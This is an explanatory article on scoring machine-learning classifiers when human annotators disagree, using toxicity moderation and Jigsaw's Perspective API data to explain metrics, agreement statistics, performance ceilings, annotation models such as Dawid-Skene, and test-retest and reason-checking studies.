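# When machine-learning metrics and people disagree about quality, and how to reconcile them

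## How systems are scored against human labels

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as toxic and acceptable comments or healthy and diseased scans. Developers usually score a classifier by running it on items that people have already labelled and counting how often its output matches the labels. This works well where people agree. Hardly anyone disputes whether a photograph shows a cat, so a classifier that matches the label will satisfy nearly everyone. People agree much less about which comments are toxic or which of two chatbot answers is better. On tasks like these, a classifier can match its labels closely and still make decisions that many of its users think are wrong.

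Comment toxicity is the standard example. Since 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API, a free service that gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Such systems do extremely well on the usual measure, ROC AUC, where guessing scores .5 and ranking every toxic comment above every harmless one scores 1. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports .95 for the best published model on Jigsaw's public dataset. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Jigsaw and Google, reports .974 for Perspective on English comments from its own traffic.

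*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, which Jigsaw will shut down on December 31, 2026. According to that literature, Perspective too often flags African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs (slurs that the targeted group now uses for itself), and it misses hate that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, users ran into false alarms on comments that mentioned an identity, even though the Jigsaw team had audited the human labels and found that the model did well on its test data.

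### From many answers to one label

Gordon and colleagues break the pipeline that produces scores like .95 into three steps. First, several annotators, often crowd workers, label each item according to a written policy, and the developers combine their answers into one label, usually by majority vote. Next, the developers train a model on these aggregated labels. Last, they run the model on items held out of training and compare its predictions with those items' aggregated labels.

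Jigsaw's public dataset holds about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform for news sites. Four to ten annotators rated each comment, with more assigned to the comments that looked most uncertain. The file stores each comment's label share, the fraction of annotators who called it toxic. Jigsaw's public competition on these data treated comments with a share of .5 or more as "toxic" and the rest as "not toxic", according to the dataset's description, Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*.

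Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme lets a comment count as toxic if it meets either condition, so the labels are based on a looser definition than the one given to users.

If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, a majority vote labels it "toxic", just as it would if all ten had agreed. The label doesn't show how many annotators disagreed or who they were, for instance whether they shared a dialect with the writer. It is also less certain than it looks. If the project had hired only five of those ten annotators, 66 of the 252 possible panels, or about one in four, would have produced the opposite label. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) attributes the loss of information about disagreement to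 projects that either hire too few annotators to capture the range of opinion or capture it and then force a consensus with a vote.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and ROC AUC

Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, 100 of them with the aggregated label "toxic", and a filter removes 130.

| | Label: toxic | Label: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Filter keeps | 20 | 850 | 870 |
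| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of comments on which the filter and the label match, here (80 + 850) / 1,000, or 93%. A filter that never removed anything would still score 90%. *Precision* is the share of removed comments that are labelled toxic, here 80 / 130, or 62%. *Recall* is the share of toxic-labelled comments that the filter removes, here 80 / 100, or 80%. Precision falls when a filter removes too much, and recall falls when it removes too little.

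*ROC AUC* can't be calculated from the table alone, because it depends on the scores behind the decisions. Most filters score every comment and remove those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic comments, which raises recall, but it also removes more harmless ones, which raises the false-positive rate (50 / 900 here, or 5.6%). The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the area under that curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting half. The test set above contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so with no ties, an AUC of .95 means that the toxic comment scores higher in 85,500 of them.

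ROC AUC can be high even when many of the flagged comments are harmless, because it does not depend on how rare toxic comments are. If the test set held 9,000 harmless comments instead of 900, and the filter still removed 5.6% of them, recall and AUC would stay the same but precision would fall to 80 / 580, or 14%. Gordon and colleagues found a milder case when they evaluated a popular competition architecture on Jigsaw's data. It had a ROC AUC of .973 and a recall of .827, but a precision of only .527, meaning that nearly half of the comments it flagged were harmless by the dataset's own labels.

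Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because all four metrics treat the aggregated label as the truth. A filter gets the same credit for removing the comment that six of ten annotators labeled toxic as for removing one that all ten labeled toxic. If it keeps the six-to-four comment, it gets the full penalty for a miss, even though four of the ten annotators didn't find the comment toxic.

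### Agreement with others and with oneself

The simplest way to measure agreement between annotators is to count the pairs who agree. Ten annotators form 45 pairs. On the six-to-four comment, 15 pairs agree on "toxic" and 6 agree on "not toxic", so 21 of 45 pairs agree, or 47%. Averaged over a dataset, this percentage is misleadingly high for any task on which one answer dominates. Gordon and colleagues cite a hate-speech dataset of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of annotators called only 5% of those tweets hate speech, and the vote for hate speech was unanimous on only 1.3%. The annotators presumably agreed mostly about tweets that were clearly not hate speech.

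Kappa statistics (Cohen's for two annotators, Fleiss's for more) correct for the agreement expected by chance. They divide the observed agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction starting from disagreement, and it also handles missing answers and rating scales. The correction can be large. Two annotators who each label a random 10% of comments toxic will agree on 82% of all comments by chance (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1), so a raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only .44.

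Similar values are common in moderation. In work that Gordon and colleagues review, expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum reached a kappa of .46 and disagreed on 29% of removed posts. In a separate toxicity task, alpha was below .5 among men and even lower among women.

Researchers also use kappa to compare machines with human labels. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4-mini reached .72, the highest of the detectors tested. In one setting of *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), automated labellers rated replies with the parent comment in view and reached only .16 to .29 against the Civil Comments labels. Such a low kappa could mean either that the machine erred or that the human label was arbitrary.

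Annotators also disagree with themselves. A test-retest check, in which the same person labels the same item twice, can distinguish between two situations that produce the same vote. Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. Those six might call it toxic every time and the other four never, in which case nobody would change their answer on a second showing. Or all ten might waver, each saying "toxic" 60% of the time, in which case 48% would change their answer on average (2 × .6 × .4).

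Jigsaw's data contain 100,696 repeated annotations. For comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators called toxic, Gordon and colleagues found that people changed their answer 29% of the time, so some of the split comes from settled differences of opinion and some from wavering. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides a recorded label into four parts that kappa and alpha do not separate: the annotator's own view of the item, the item's difficulty for everyone, the annotator's stable habits, and temporary noise in the annotator's judgment.

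### Two questions about one system

Accuracy, precision, recall and ROC AUC measure how many aggregated labels a system matches, but Gordon and colleagues argue that a designer usually wants to know how many people would agree with the system's decisions.

Suppose ten annotators rate each of 100 comments, and every comment gets six votes for "toxic" and four for "not toxic". If the majority vote sets the label, a filter that removes all 100 comments has 100% precision and recall, even though 400 of the 1,000 votes were "not toxic". Agreement with the majority label is nearly the same as agreement with individual annotators for cat photographs, but the two differ widely for toxicity. When Gordon and colleagues re-scored Jigsaw's toxicity task against individual annotators, the ROC AUC fell from .95 to about .73.

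A system can report a probability instead of a verdict, but a site still has to decide whether to remove a comment. Jigsaw had something like such probabilities in mind when it released the individual annotations. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explained that if seven of ten people call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% chance that the next reader will. Gordon and colleagues stress that even if a model predicts the spread of opinion perfectly, many people will reject decisions based on its predictions. Perspective's scores are not such probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues note that they do not correspond to annotator agreement, and that Jigsaw normalised them against an artificial half-toxic dataset.

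"People" in the second question can mean annotators or stakeholders. Annotators labelled the data or rate the output. Stakeholders are everyone who uses the system, is affected by it or must accept its decisions, such as the commenter whose post disappears, the readers, the moderators and the publisher. Most stakeholders never labelled anything. Gordon and colleagues concede that a dataset's annotators may not represent its stakeholders, and that this can hurt a score against individual annotators more than a score against the majority, because aggregation can hide differences between the two groups.

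Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were, so Hartmann and colleagues could not determine whether it over-flagged dialect because of the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) examined the role of annotator identity directly by having annotators of different identities label 25,500 Civil Comments items. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ identities, a third mentioned African-American identities, and a third mentioned neither.

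Researchers long treated disagreement between annotators as noise, a sign of vague instructions or careless workers. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against that view with examples from medical text. One sentence described using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, and annotators split over whether it said that antibiotics treat typhus. They all agreed about a plainer sentence on the same drug and disease, so the split carried information about the first sentence. Aroyo and Welty also found that stricter guidelines removed such splits without improving the data. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the phenomenon its current name. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold, and she distinguished it from plain errors such as slips of attention. Some evaluations now take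 this variation into account, and *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes shared tasks that compare a model's predicted spread of labels with the observed one. But Plank found that aggregation was still the most widely adopted solution, and Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe the same habit in the data used to train chat assistants. More than 30% of the examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases, yet the major public datasets of this kind keep only a single annotator's choice or one merged label for each example.

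## Theory: what a score can and cannot show when people disagree

A filter must either keep or remove a comment, so when annotators disagree about the comment, either decision will conflict with some of their labels. If 60% of annotators call a comment harmless, a filter that keeps it agrees with 60% of them, and a filter that removes it agrees with 40%. Choosing at random is no better than keeping it, because agreement would average between 40% and 60%.

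Over a whole test set, a system's expected agreement with a randomly chosen annotator is the share of annotators who gave the system's answer on each item, averaged over the items. On any item, that share can't exceed the share who chose the most common label, so the system's overall agreement can't exceed the average of these largest shares. This ceiling applies to any system that gives one answer per item. The majority oracle, a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the most common label, reaches it.

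*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) expresses the same fact as an error rate. With two labels, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, known as the Bayes error, is the average of each item's smaller label share. Calculating it requires only the shares, not a model or access to the items.

### Three comments

Suppose a site receives three comments, A, B and C, equally often, and a large pool of annotators splits over them as follows.

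| Comment | Annotators who say "toxic" | Aggregated label | Annotators who agree with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | not toxic | 90% |
| B | 40% | not toxic | 60% |
| C | 80% | toxic | 80% |

The majority oracle keeps A and B and removes C. It scores 100% against the aggregated labels and (90 + 60 + 80) / 3, or 76.7%, against individual annotators. More training data or a better architecture wouldn't raise the second figure, because the remaining 23.3% comes from annotators disagreeing with each other.

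Accuracy against aggregated labels counts every mistake equally, so a filter that wrongly removes comment A and one that wrongly removes comment B both score 66.7%. But the first agrees with annotators 50% of the time and the second 70%, since 40% of annotators wanted B removed. Accuracy can even rank two systems in the wrong order. On a test set of 100 comments, a filter that makes one mistake on a comment everyone judged the same way loses a full percentage point of agreement with annotators. A filter that makes two mistakes on comments that split annotators 60 to 40 loses only 0.4 of a point in total, even though its accuracy is lower.

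### Other metrics have other ceilings

The 76.7% is a limit on accuracy. To see what happens to other metrics, suppose that ten annotators label each comment in the proportions above and that every answer counts as a separate test case. This gives 30 answers, 13 "toxic" and 17 "not toxic". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
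| Removes C (majority oracle) | 76.7% | 80% | 61.5% | .70 | .75 |
| Removes B and C | 70% | 60% | 92.3% | .73 | .73 |
| Removes everything | 43.3% | 43.3% | 100% | .60 | .50 |
| Scores each comment by its toxic share | – | – | – | – | .82 |

The oracle's 61.5% recall isn't the highest possible, because a filter that removes everything has perfect recall. Its F1 isn't the highest possible either, because removing B as well as C raises recall more than it lowers precision. The oracle has the best precision in the table, but only because of which comments the example includes. If the site also received a comment with a toxic share of .55, the oracle would remove it and the oracle's precision would drop to 67.5%, while a filter that removed only C would stay at 80%.

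The ROC AUC is the share of pairs of one "toxic" and one "not toxic" answer that a model ranks correctly, with ties counting half. The 13 "toxic" and 17 "not toxic" answers form 221 such pairs. The oracle, which gives C a score of 1 and the other two comments a score of 0, gets 120 pairs right and ties on 91, for an AUC of (120 + 45.5) / 221, or .75. A model that outputs the toxic shares themselves (.1, .4 and .8) gets 156 pairs right and ties on 49, for an AUC of .82, because it ranks B above A while the oracle ties them. No other ordering of the three comments beats it. So a ROC AUC calculated from yes-or-no majority predictions understates what a model with graded scores could reach, even against individual annotators.

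### Estimating the ceiling from a few annotators

In practice, we know only the answers of the few people who labelled each item, not the shares in the whole pool. Small panels appear to agree more than the pool they come from. If 40% of the pool would call comment B toxic, the true ceiling on B is 60%, but the largest share will average 70% in a panel of five and 76% in a panel of three. With a single annotator it is always 100%, so a dataset with one answer per item appears to have no ceiling.

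Ishida and colleagues proved that this estimate is biased, and Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) worked out the direction and size of the bias in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true error, so it never sets the ceiling too low. The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators on items with a clear majority, but only with the square root of that number on items close to an even split. This slower rate is a problem for toxicity data, where even splits are common and panels are small.

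A ceiling also applies only to the people and conditions that produced the shares. Ushio and colleagues discuss an apparent violation in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. On a two-class version of the task, a neural network called the Vision Transformer misclassified 0.05% of the test images, which was below the supposed minimum error. Small panels can't explain this, because each image had around 50 annotators, and having too few would have made the minimum look too low. Ushio and colleagues point to the labelling process. The original labels effectively came from full-size pictures, but the annotators who supplied the shares saw shrunken versions and were less certain, so the network's score and its ceiling came from different tasks.

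### One true answer per item

The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it holds whatever the labels mean. Whether the 23.3% is a concern depends on why the annotators disagree. A filter that keeps comment B is right if B is harmless and 40% of annotators got it wrong, but it overrides those annotators if they were expressing a considered opinion. Statistical models of annotation differ in which of these they assume.

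The oldest model discussed here assumes that every item has one true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, in which doctors may record different answers for the same patient. Each annotator has a table of the probability of each answer for each true category, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) call a confusion matrix. For example, one annotator might label 90% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones as toxic. The model also assumes that annotators err independently of each other once the true category is fixed.

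Neither the true answers nor the error rates are known, so the method estimates each from the other:

1. Start with a guess at each item's true answer, usually the label shares.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate how common each category is and how often each annotator gives each answer to it.
3. Treat those rates as correct, and recalculate the probability of each true answer for each item. To do this, multiply how common the category is by the probability that each annotator would have responded as they did, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
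4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is called the "E-step" and step 2 the "M-step" in the documentation for `crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene`, a current implementation from Toloka. Dawid and Skene described the procedure as slow but sure.

A model that accounts for each annotator's reliability can overturn a majority vote. This example adapts one from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* to comment moderation. Suppose 20% of comments are toxic, and two annotators label a comment "toxic" while a third labels it "not toxic". The first annotator says "toxic" for 75% of toxic comments and 40% of harmless ones, the second for 65% and 30%, and the third for 90% and 20%. Multiplying the share of comments in each class by the probabilities of these three answers gives .2 × .75 × .65 × .1 = .00975 for "toxic" and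 .8 × .4 × .3 × .8 = .0768 for "not toxic". After rescaling, the comment has only an 11% chance of being toxic, despite the two-to-one vote. The model also gives no weight to an annotator whose answers are unrelated to the item.

Two annotators aren't enough to fit this model. With two labels, the model has five unknowns: how common toxic comments are, plus two error rates for each annotator. But two annotators can produce only four combinations of answers, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers. A third annotator raises both the unknowns and the independent numbers to seven. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same point about medical diagnosis, using the example of three radiologists who independently evaluated the same patients.

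Even with enough annotators, the Dawid-Skene model can fit badly because it assumes that all toxic comments are equally hard to recognise. It therefore predicts that a blatant threat and a subtle insult will split the same panel in about the same way. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, found that the model fails to reproduce the distribution of real ratings, and they added a difficulty level for each item, among other changes. Their version still infers a single consensus category for each comment, so it can explain why people disagreed but not how two of them could both be right.

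### One answer per group, or per person

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes that assumption by giving each item one true answer *per group* of annotators. The model assumes that annotators always give their group's answer when they are paying attention. Otherwise they answer out of habit, regardless of the item. The paper calls these answers "spam", although the term also covers honest mistakes. The model estimates each group's answers and each annotator's reliability together.

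The test of NUTMEG used simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with five answers each. As the groups differed on more items, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods continued to recover the majority group's answers but got more of the minority's wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its estimates of the annotators' reliability also had a correlation of .81 with their true reliability, against .58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes each item has one true answer. Since the simulation followed NUTMEG's own assumptions, its better results are not very surprising. The more useful finding is that the other methods can mistake a careful annotator from a minority group for a bad one.

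The model needs more annotators per item when the minority group is small. In a simulation with 10% spam, the groups differed on a fifth of the items. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, five annotators per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's answers. When it made up 10%, even 15 per item were not enough.

The results on real ratings were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education and trained classifiers to predict each group's answers. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on majority votes or the raw answers. For offensiveness, which is much closer to toxicity, there was no significant difference. When they read the examples, they found disputes such as whether an encouraging remark is offensive if it contains vulgar language. They concluded that people disagreed about offensiveness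 for reasons unrelated to their demographic group.

That result favours a third model, in which each person has their own settled answer to each item, called their *primary label*, but occasionally gives a different one. Gordon and colleagues used this model to re-score Jigsaw's data, correcting the label shares for the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label differs from the primary one. If everyone always gave their primary label, the ceiling in the three-comment example would still be 76.7%, but no one would be in error. A system could exceed that ceiling only by giving different people different answers, for instance by letting each reader set their own filter.

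### Data that could separate the models

An ordinary label file, with one answer per annotator per item and no information about the annotators, is often not enough to tell which model of the disagreement is right. If four out of ten annotators dissent, they could have made mistakes, they could belong to one group that shares a different view, or they could each have their own opinion.

Asking people to label the same item twice helps identify slips, because people often correct a slip the second time but repeat a settled view. On comments in Jigsaw's data that split annotators almost evenly, people changed their answers too rarely for the whole split to come from independent slips by identical annotators. But an annotator who doesn't know a slang term will misread it both times, so test-retest data can't show whether a consistent answer is an error or an opinion.

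Information about the annotators helps test the group model, which predicts that members of a group agree with each other apart from slips. If people disagree as much within groups as between them, as they seem to about offensiveness, either the grouping is wrong or the differences are personal. If each annotator labels enough items, the pattern of dissent can also help distinguish hard items from shared points of view. Errors on a hard item should come from all sorts of people, while people who share a point of view should repeatedly dissent together.

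None of this shows who is right. In medicine, a later biopsy can sometimes show that, but no comparable test exists for whether a comment is toxic. The closest substitute may be to ask annotators for their reasons. Ivey and colleagues point to work by Weber-Genzel and colleagues that collects and evaluates annotators' explanations to separate errors from valid disagreement. This takes more effort than adding a demographic question.

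### Does agreement between annotators cap a model's performance?

A model can agree with people more than people agree with each other, although many researchers have claimed that it can't. The three comments show how. If a share *p* of annotators calls a comment toxic, two annotators drawn at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 82% for A, 52% for B and 68% for C, or 67.3% on average. The majority oracle agrees with a random annotator 76.7% of the time and with the consensus 100% of the time. Whatever the split, two random annotators never agree more often than the oracle agrees with one of them, because the oracle always gives the majority label and an annotator may give the minority one.

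But a real model has to learn the majority answer from noisy labels. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated this with two annotators whose probability of saying "yes" depended on a single number attached to each item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple model trained on the combined labels reached an average F1 of .67 against each annotator, while the two annotators reached .58 against each other. Richie and colleagues scored the model against individual annotators, who are harder to match than a consensus.

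They then made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for saying "yes", and hid some of the annotators' information from the model. The model did better in 46 of 54 combinations. Larger differences between the annotators helped it, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. It did worse mostly when it lacked important information and its predictions were noisy. That may explain why the claim once seemed true, since for a long time most language models missed much of what annotators could see.

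According to Richie and colleagues, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) had already found 20 real systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators, which was supposed to be the limit. Neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find evidence for that limit. Agreement is still informative. In the first simulation it correlated at .48 with the model's performance, and *SemClinBr*, a paper about Portuguese clinical notes, quotes an earlier view that agreement shows how hard a task is but doesn't cap how well systems can do.

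Some papers still treat agreement between people as an upper limit for models. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) describes human annotations as a clear upper bound because every model it tested agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, but a better model might not. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) sets the bound at the average agreement between one annotator's answers and the aggregated answers. It warns that models may exceed this bound because it is only an estimate, but they could exceed it even with perfect data. In the three-comment example, the bound would be 76.7%, yet the majority oracle matches the aggregated labels every time. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, describes the limit as a long-held assumption that is now in doubt because of language models.

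The opposite mistake is to call a model superhuman because it agrees with human ratings more often than people agree with each other. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests how well systems rate scientific figures, the system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two annotators came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that these are different quantities. An average of several people's ratings is easier to match than any one person's, because individual quirks partly cancel out.

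Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out how to support a claim that a model is more accurate than human annotators if each item has a hidden true answer. They assume that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two annotators are then both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, so the average annotator's accuracy can't exceed the square root of the average agreement. As a lower bound on the model's accuracy, they use its agreement with the aggregated labels. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they calculated that the average annotator was right at most 90.4% of the time, while one model matched 91.9% of the aggregated labels. They concluded that the model was almost certainly more accurate than the average annotator. The lower bound is the weak point because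 it assumes that when the aggregated label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to make the same error. A model trained on those annotators' labels may well have learned their shared mistakes. The argument also requires a hidden true answer, which may not exist for toxicity.

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, measured all three kinds of agreement on real data. Four annotators and an automated judge, a model that stands in for human annotators, rated how well 168 generated images matched a description. Kappa averaged .53 between pairs of annotators, ranged from .53 to .58 between the judge and each annotator, and was .73 between the judge and the majority, higher than for any pair of people. By these figures, the judge was as good as a fifth annotator. But in a second round, on 40 new prompts, the judge scored images made from short reference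 descriptions .38 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 2, than images made from the generator's own longer reasoning. Two human annotators put the difference at .03.

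## Repeated-labelling studies: where disagreement comes from

Suppose ten annotators rate the comment "Nice work, genius" and four of them call it harmless. One meant to click "toxic" and missed. Another took "toxic" to cover only insults and threats, because the instructions didn't mention sarcasm. A third couldn't see that the comment was a reply to someone who had just lost their job. The fourth had none of these problems and thinks that mild sarcasm isn't toxic. The four labels are identical, but the first three come from a slip, unclear instructions and missing information, and only the fourth reflects a real disagreement with the majority about toxicity.

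Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that each cause of disagreement needs its own remedy, and recommend retraining annotators who make errors, rewriting instructions that leave the answer open, and reprocessing or dropping items that don't contain enough information. They also suggest better instructions for differences in values. This is more debatable, since Aroyo and Welty found that stricter guidelines could remove disagreements without improving the data. Harvey and colleagues also warn against treating all low agreement as error. They cite a study in which managers did this, rejecting the work of many annotators and refusing to pay them.

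*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which is about online toxicity, gives a similar list of causes: differences between annotators, problems with the comment, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, Sandri and colleagues found in 2023 that differences of view were the main cause of disagreement about offensive language.

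Detecting each cause requires a different kind of extra data.

| Cause | Study design that can detect it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Ask the same person again, or have them check their own reasons | The answer changes, or the person withdraws it |
| Unclear item or instructions | Collect reasons, or give two random groups different wording | People answered different questions, or the new wording shrinks the split |
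| Missing information | Show the missing context to a random half of the annotators | The split shrinks in that half |
| Settled difference of view | Retest people who have each labelled many items, and record their backgrounds | The same people dissent in the same way each time |

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers rarely run retests. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported annotators' agreement with themselves, more than half of them about machine translation. When Harvey and colleagues raised retesting with their interviewees, some seemed not to have heard of it.

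Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it, so a short gap between the two rounds can inflate self-agreement. Of the 56 papers, 15 didn't give enough information to work out the gap, and most of the others repeated items within a single session. Two papers that compared different gaps found that consistency fell as the gap grew. Many published figures for self-agreement are therefore probably too high.

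Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own retest with a gap of two weeks. They took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed. The tasks were to judge whether a text is offensive, what its sentiment is, whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and whether a word refers to something (anaphora). Thirty crowd workers started and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks. Overall, workers gave the same answer in both rounds 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time.

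Comparing how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves gives a rough measure of the stable differences among them. If annotators were interchangeable, each with the same chance of giving each label to a given item, the two rates would be exactly equal. Any extra disagreement between people must come from stable differences.

| Task | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Share of disagreement from stable differences |
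|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
| Entailment | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 23% |

On the offence task, individuals' inconsistency when labelling the same item again accounted for about four-fifths of the disagreement between people. The stable share, meaning the part due to settled differences of view, was only about a fifth, which is surprisingly small for a task that researchers usually treat as a matter of opinion. Entailment, which sounds more objective, had the largest stable share. But the sample was small, and the offence result may not carry over to other toxicity data. The same calculation gives a stable share of about 40% for the closely split Jigsaw comments on which Gordon and colleagues found that people changed their answer 29% of the time.

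A changed answer isn't necessarily a slip, either. The person may have been torn both times, or may have changed their mind in between. A few careless workers can't explain the inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found, because even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least consistent 67.5%. (A retest rate also isn't a flip rate, since the slip could have been in either round.)

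*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who labelled the same texts inconsistently. The reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven roles, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of .47 to .73 between rounds, but the kappas for the roles were only .17 to .29. The reader had designed the seven categories, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the same role often started one step earlier or later, a pattern that carelessness would be unlikely to produce. We can't learn much about people in general from one reader, however.

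Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that retests could also explain disagreement on individual items. Under their scheme, an item is subjective if people disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled if they also disagree with themselves. To test this, two researchers with backgrounds in language processing marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks did not predict either kind of agreement (p = .26). The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from .02 on anaphora to .47 on entailment. The test therefore did not support the scheme, but the marks were too unreliable to refute it.

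### Asking for reasons and checking them

A retest can show that an annotator's answer changed, but not whether the first answer was a mistake. To find out, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, asked annotators to judge their own earlier reasoning. Four annotators (master's students and the paper's first author) first labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to give a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons.

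At least a month later, the same four people saw all of these labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it for an item rejected their own reason. The second round could only remove labels.

| Labels kept | Number kept | Different labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
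|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | .35 |
| Those whose own author still accepted the reason | 1,712 | 1.50 | .50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | .69 |

Annotators rejected only 11% of their own reasons, yet removing the labels those reasons supported raised alpha from .35 to .50. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from labels that the annotators who gave them no longer defended. The further increase to .69 after peer checks is weaker evidence of error. Peer checks remove labels that most other annotators find unreasonable, so they favour agreement by design and could also remove sincere minority views.

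Even the self-check may pick up changes of mind as well as slips. One item in the dataset gave a newspaper price that might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, followed by the statement that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the statement true, apparently misreading cents as dollars, and all four annotators later rejected the reason given for that label. Another labelled it false because the text gave the price in cents, and later withdrew that answer, although two of the other three annotators found it reasonable. Everyone saw all the reasons during the check, so this annotator may have noticed a mistake or been persuaded by someone else's reason. Weber-Genzel and colleagues treat both labels as errors.

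Some disagreement remained after both checks. These figures show that errors and valid differences can occur on the same item, but not how common either is in ordinary data, because the 500 items came from a collection chosen for its disagreement.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed these data to find out whether the disagreement came mainly from the items or from the annotators, and found that the answer depended on the definition of error. When an error meant a departure from the consensus label, items varied more than annotators did (standard deviations of .74 and .30 on the model's scale). When it meant a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected, annotators varied far more than items (1.19 and .05). Some annotators also accepted certain colleagues' reasons more often than others', even after the model adjusted for each person's strictness. The paper concludes that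 stable individual differences describe this task better than a single truth with errors around it.

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Large differences in how often people reject their own labels may only mean that some people admit mistakes more readily. The comparison of who accepted whose reasons also includes people judging their own, so part of the pattern could be a preference for one's own reasoning. The paper notes that two annotators might agree because they share a shortcut or the same training rather than a point of view. There were also only four annotators. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that they had different habits, such as one choosing "neutral" more often than the rest, and that kappa between pairs ranged from .31 to .41. Choosing "neutral" often could reflect a considered standard of proof or just caution.

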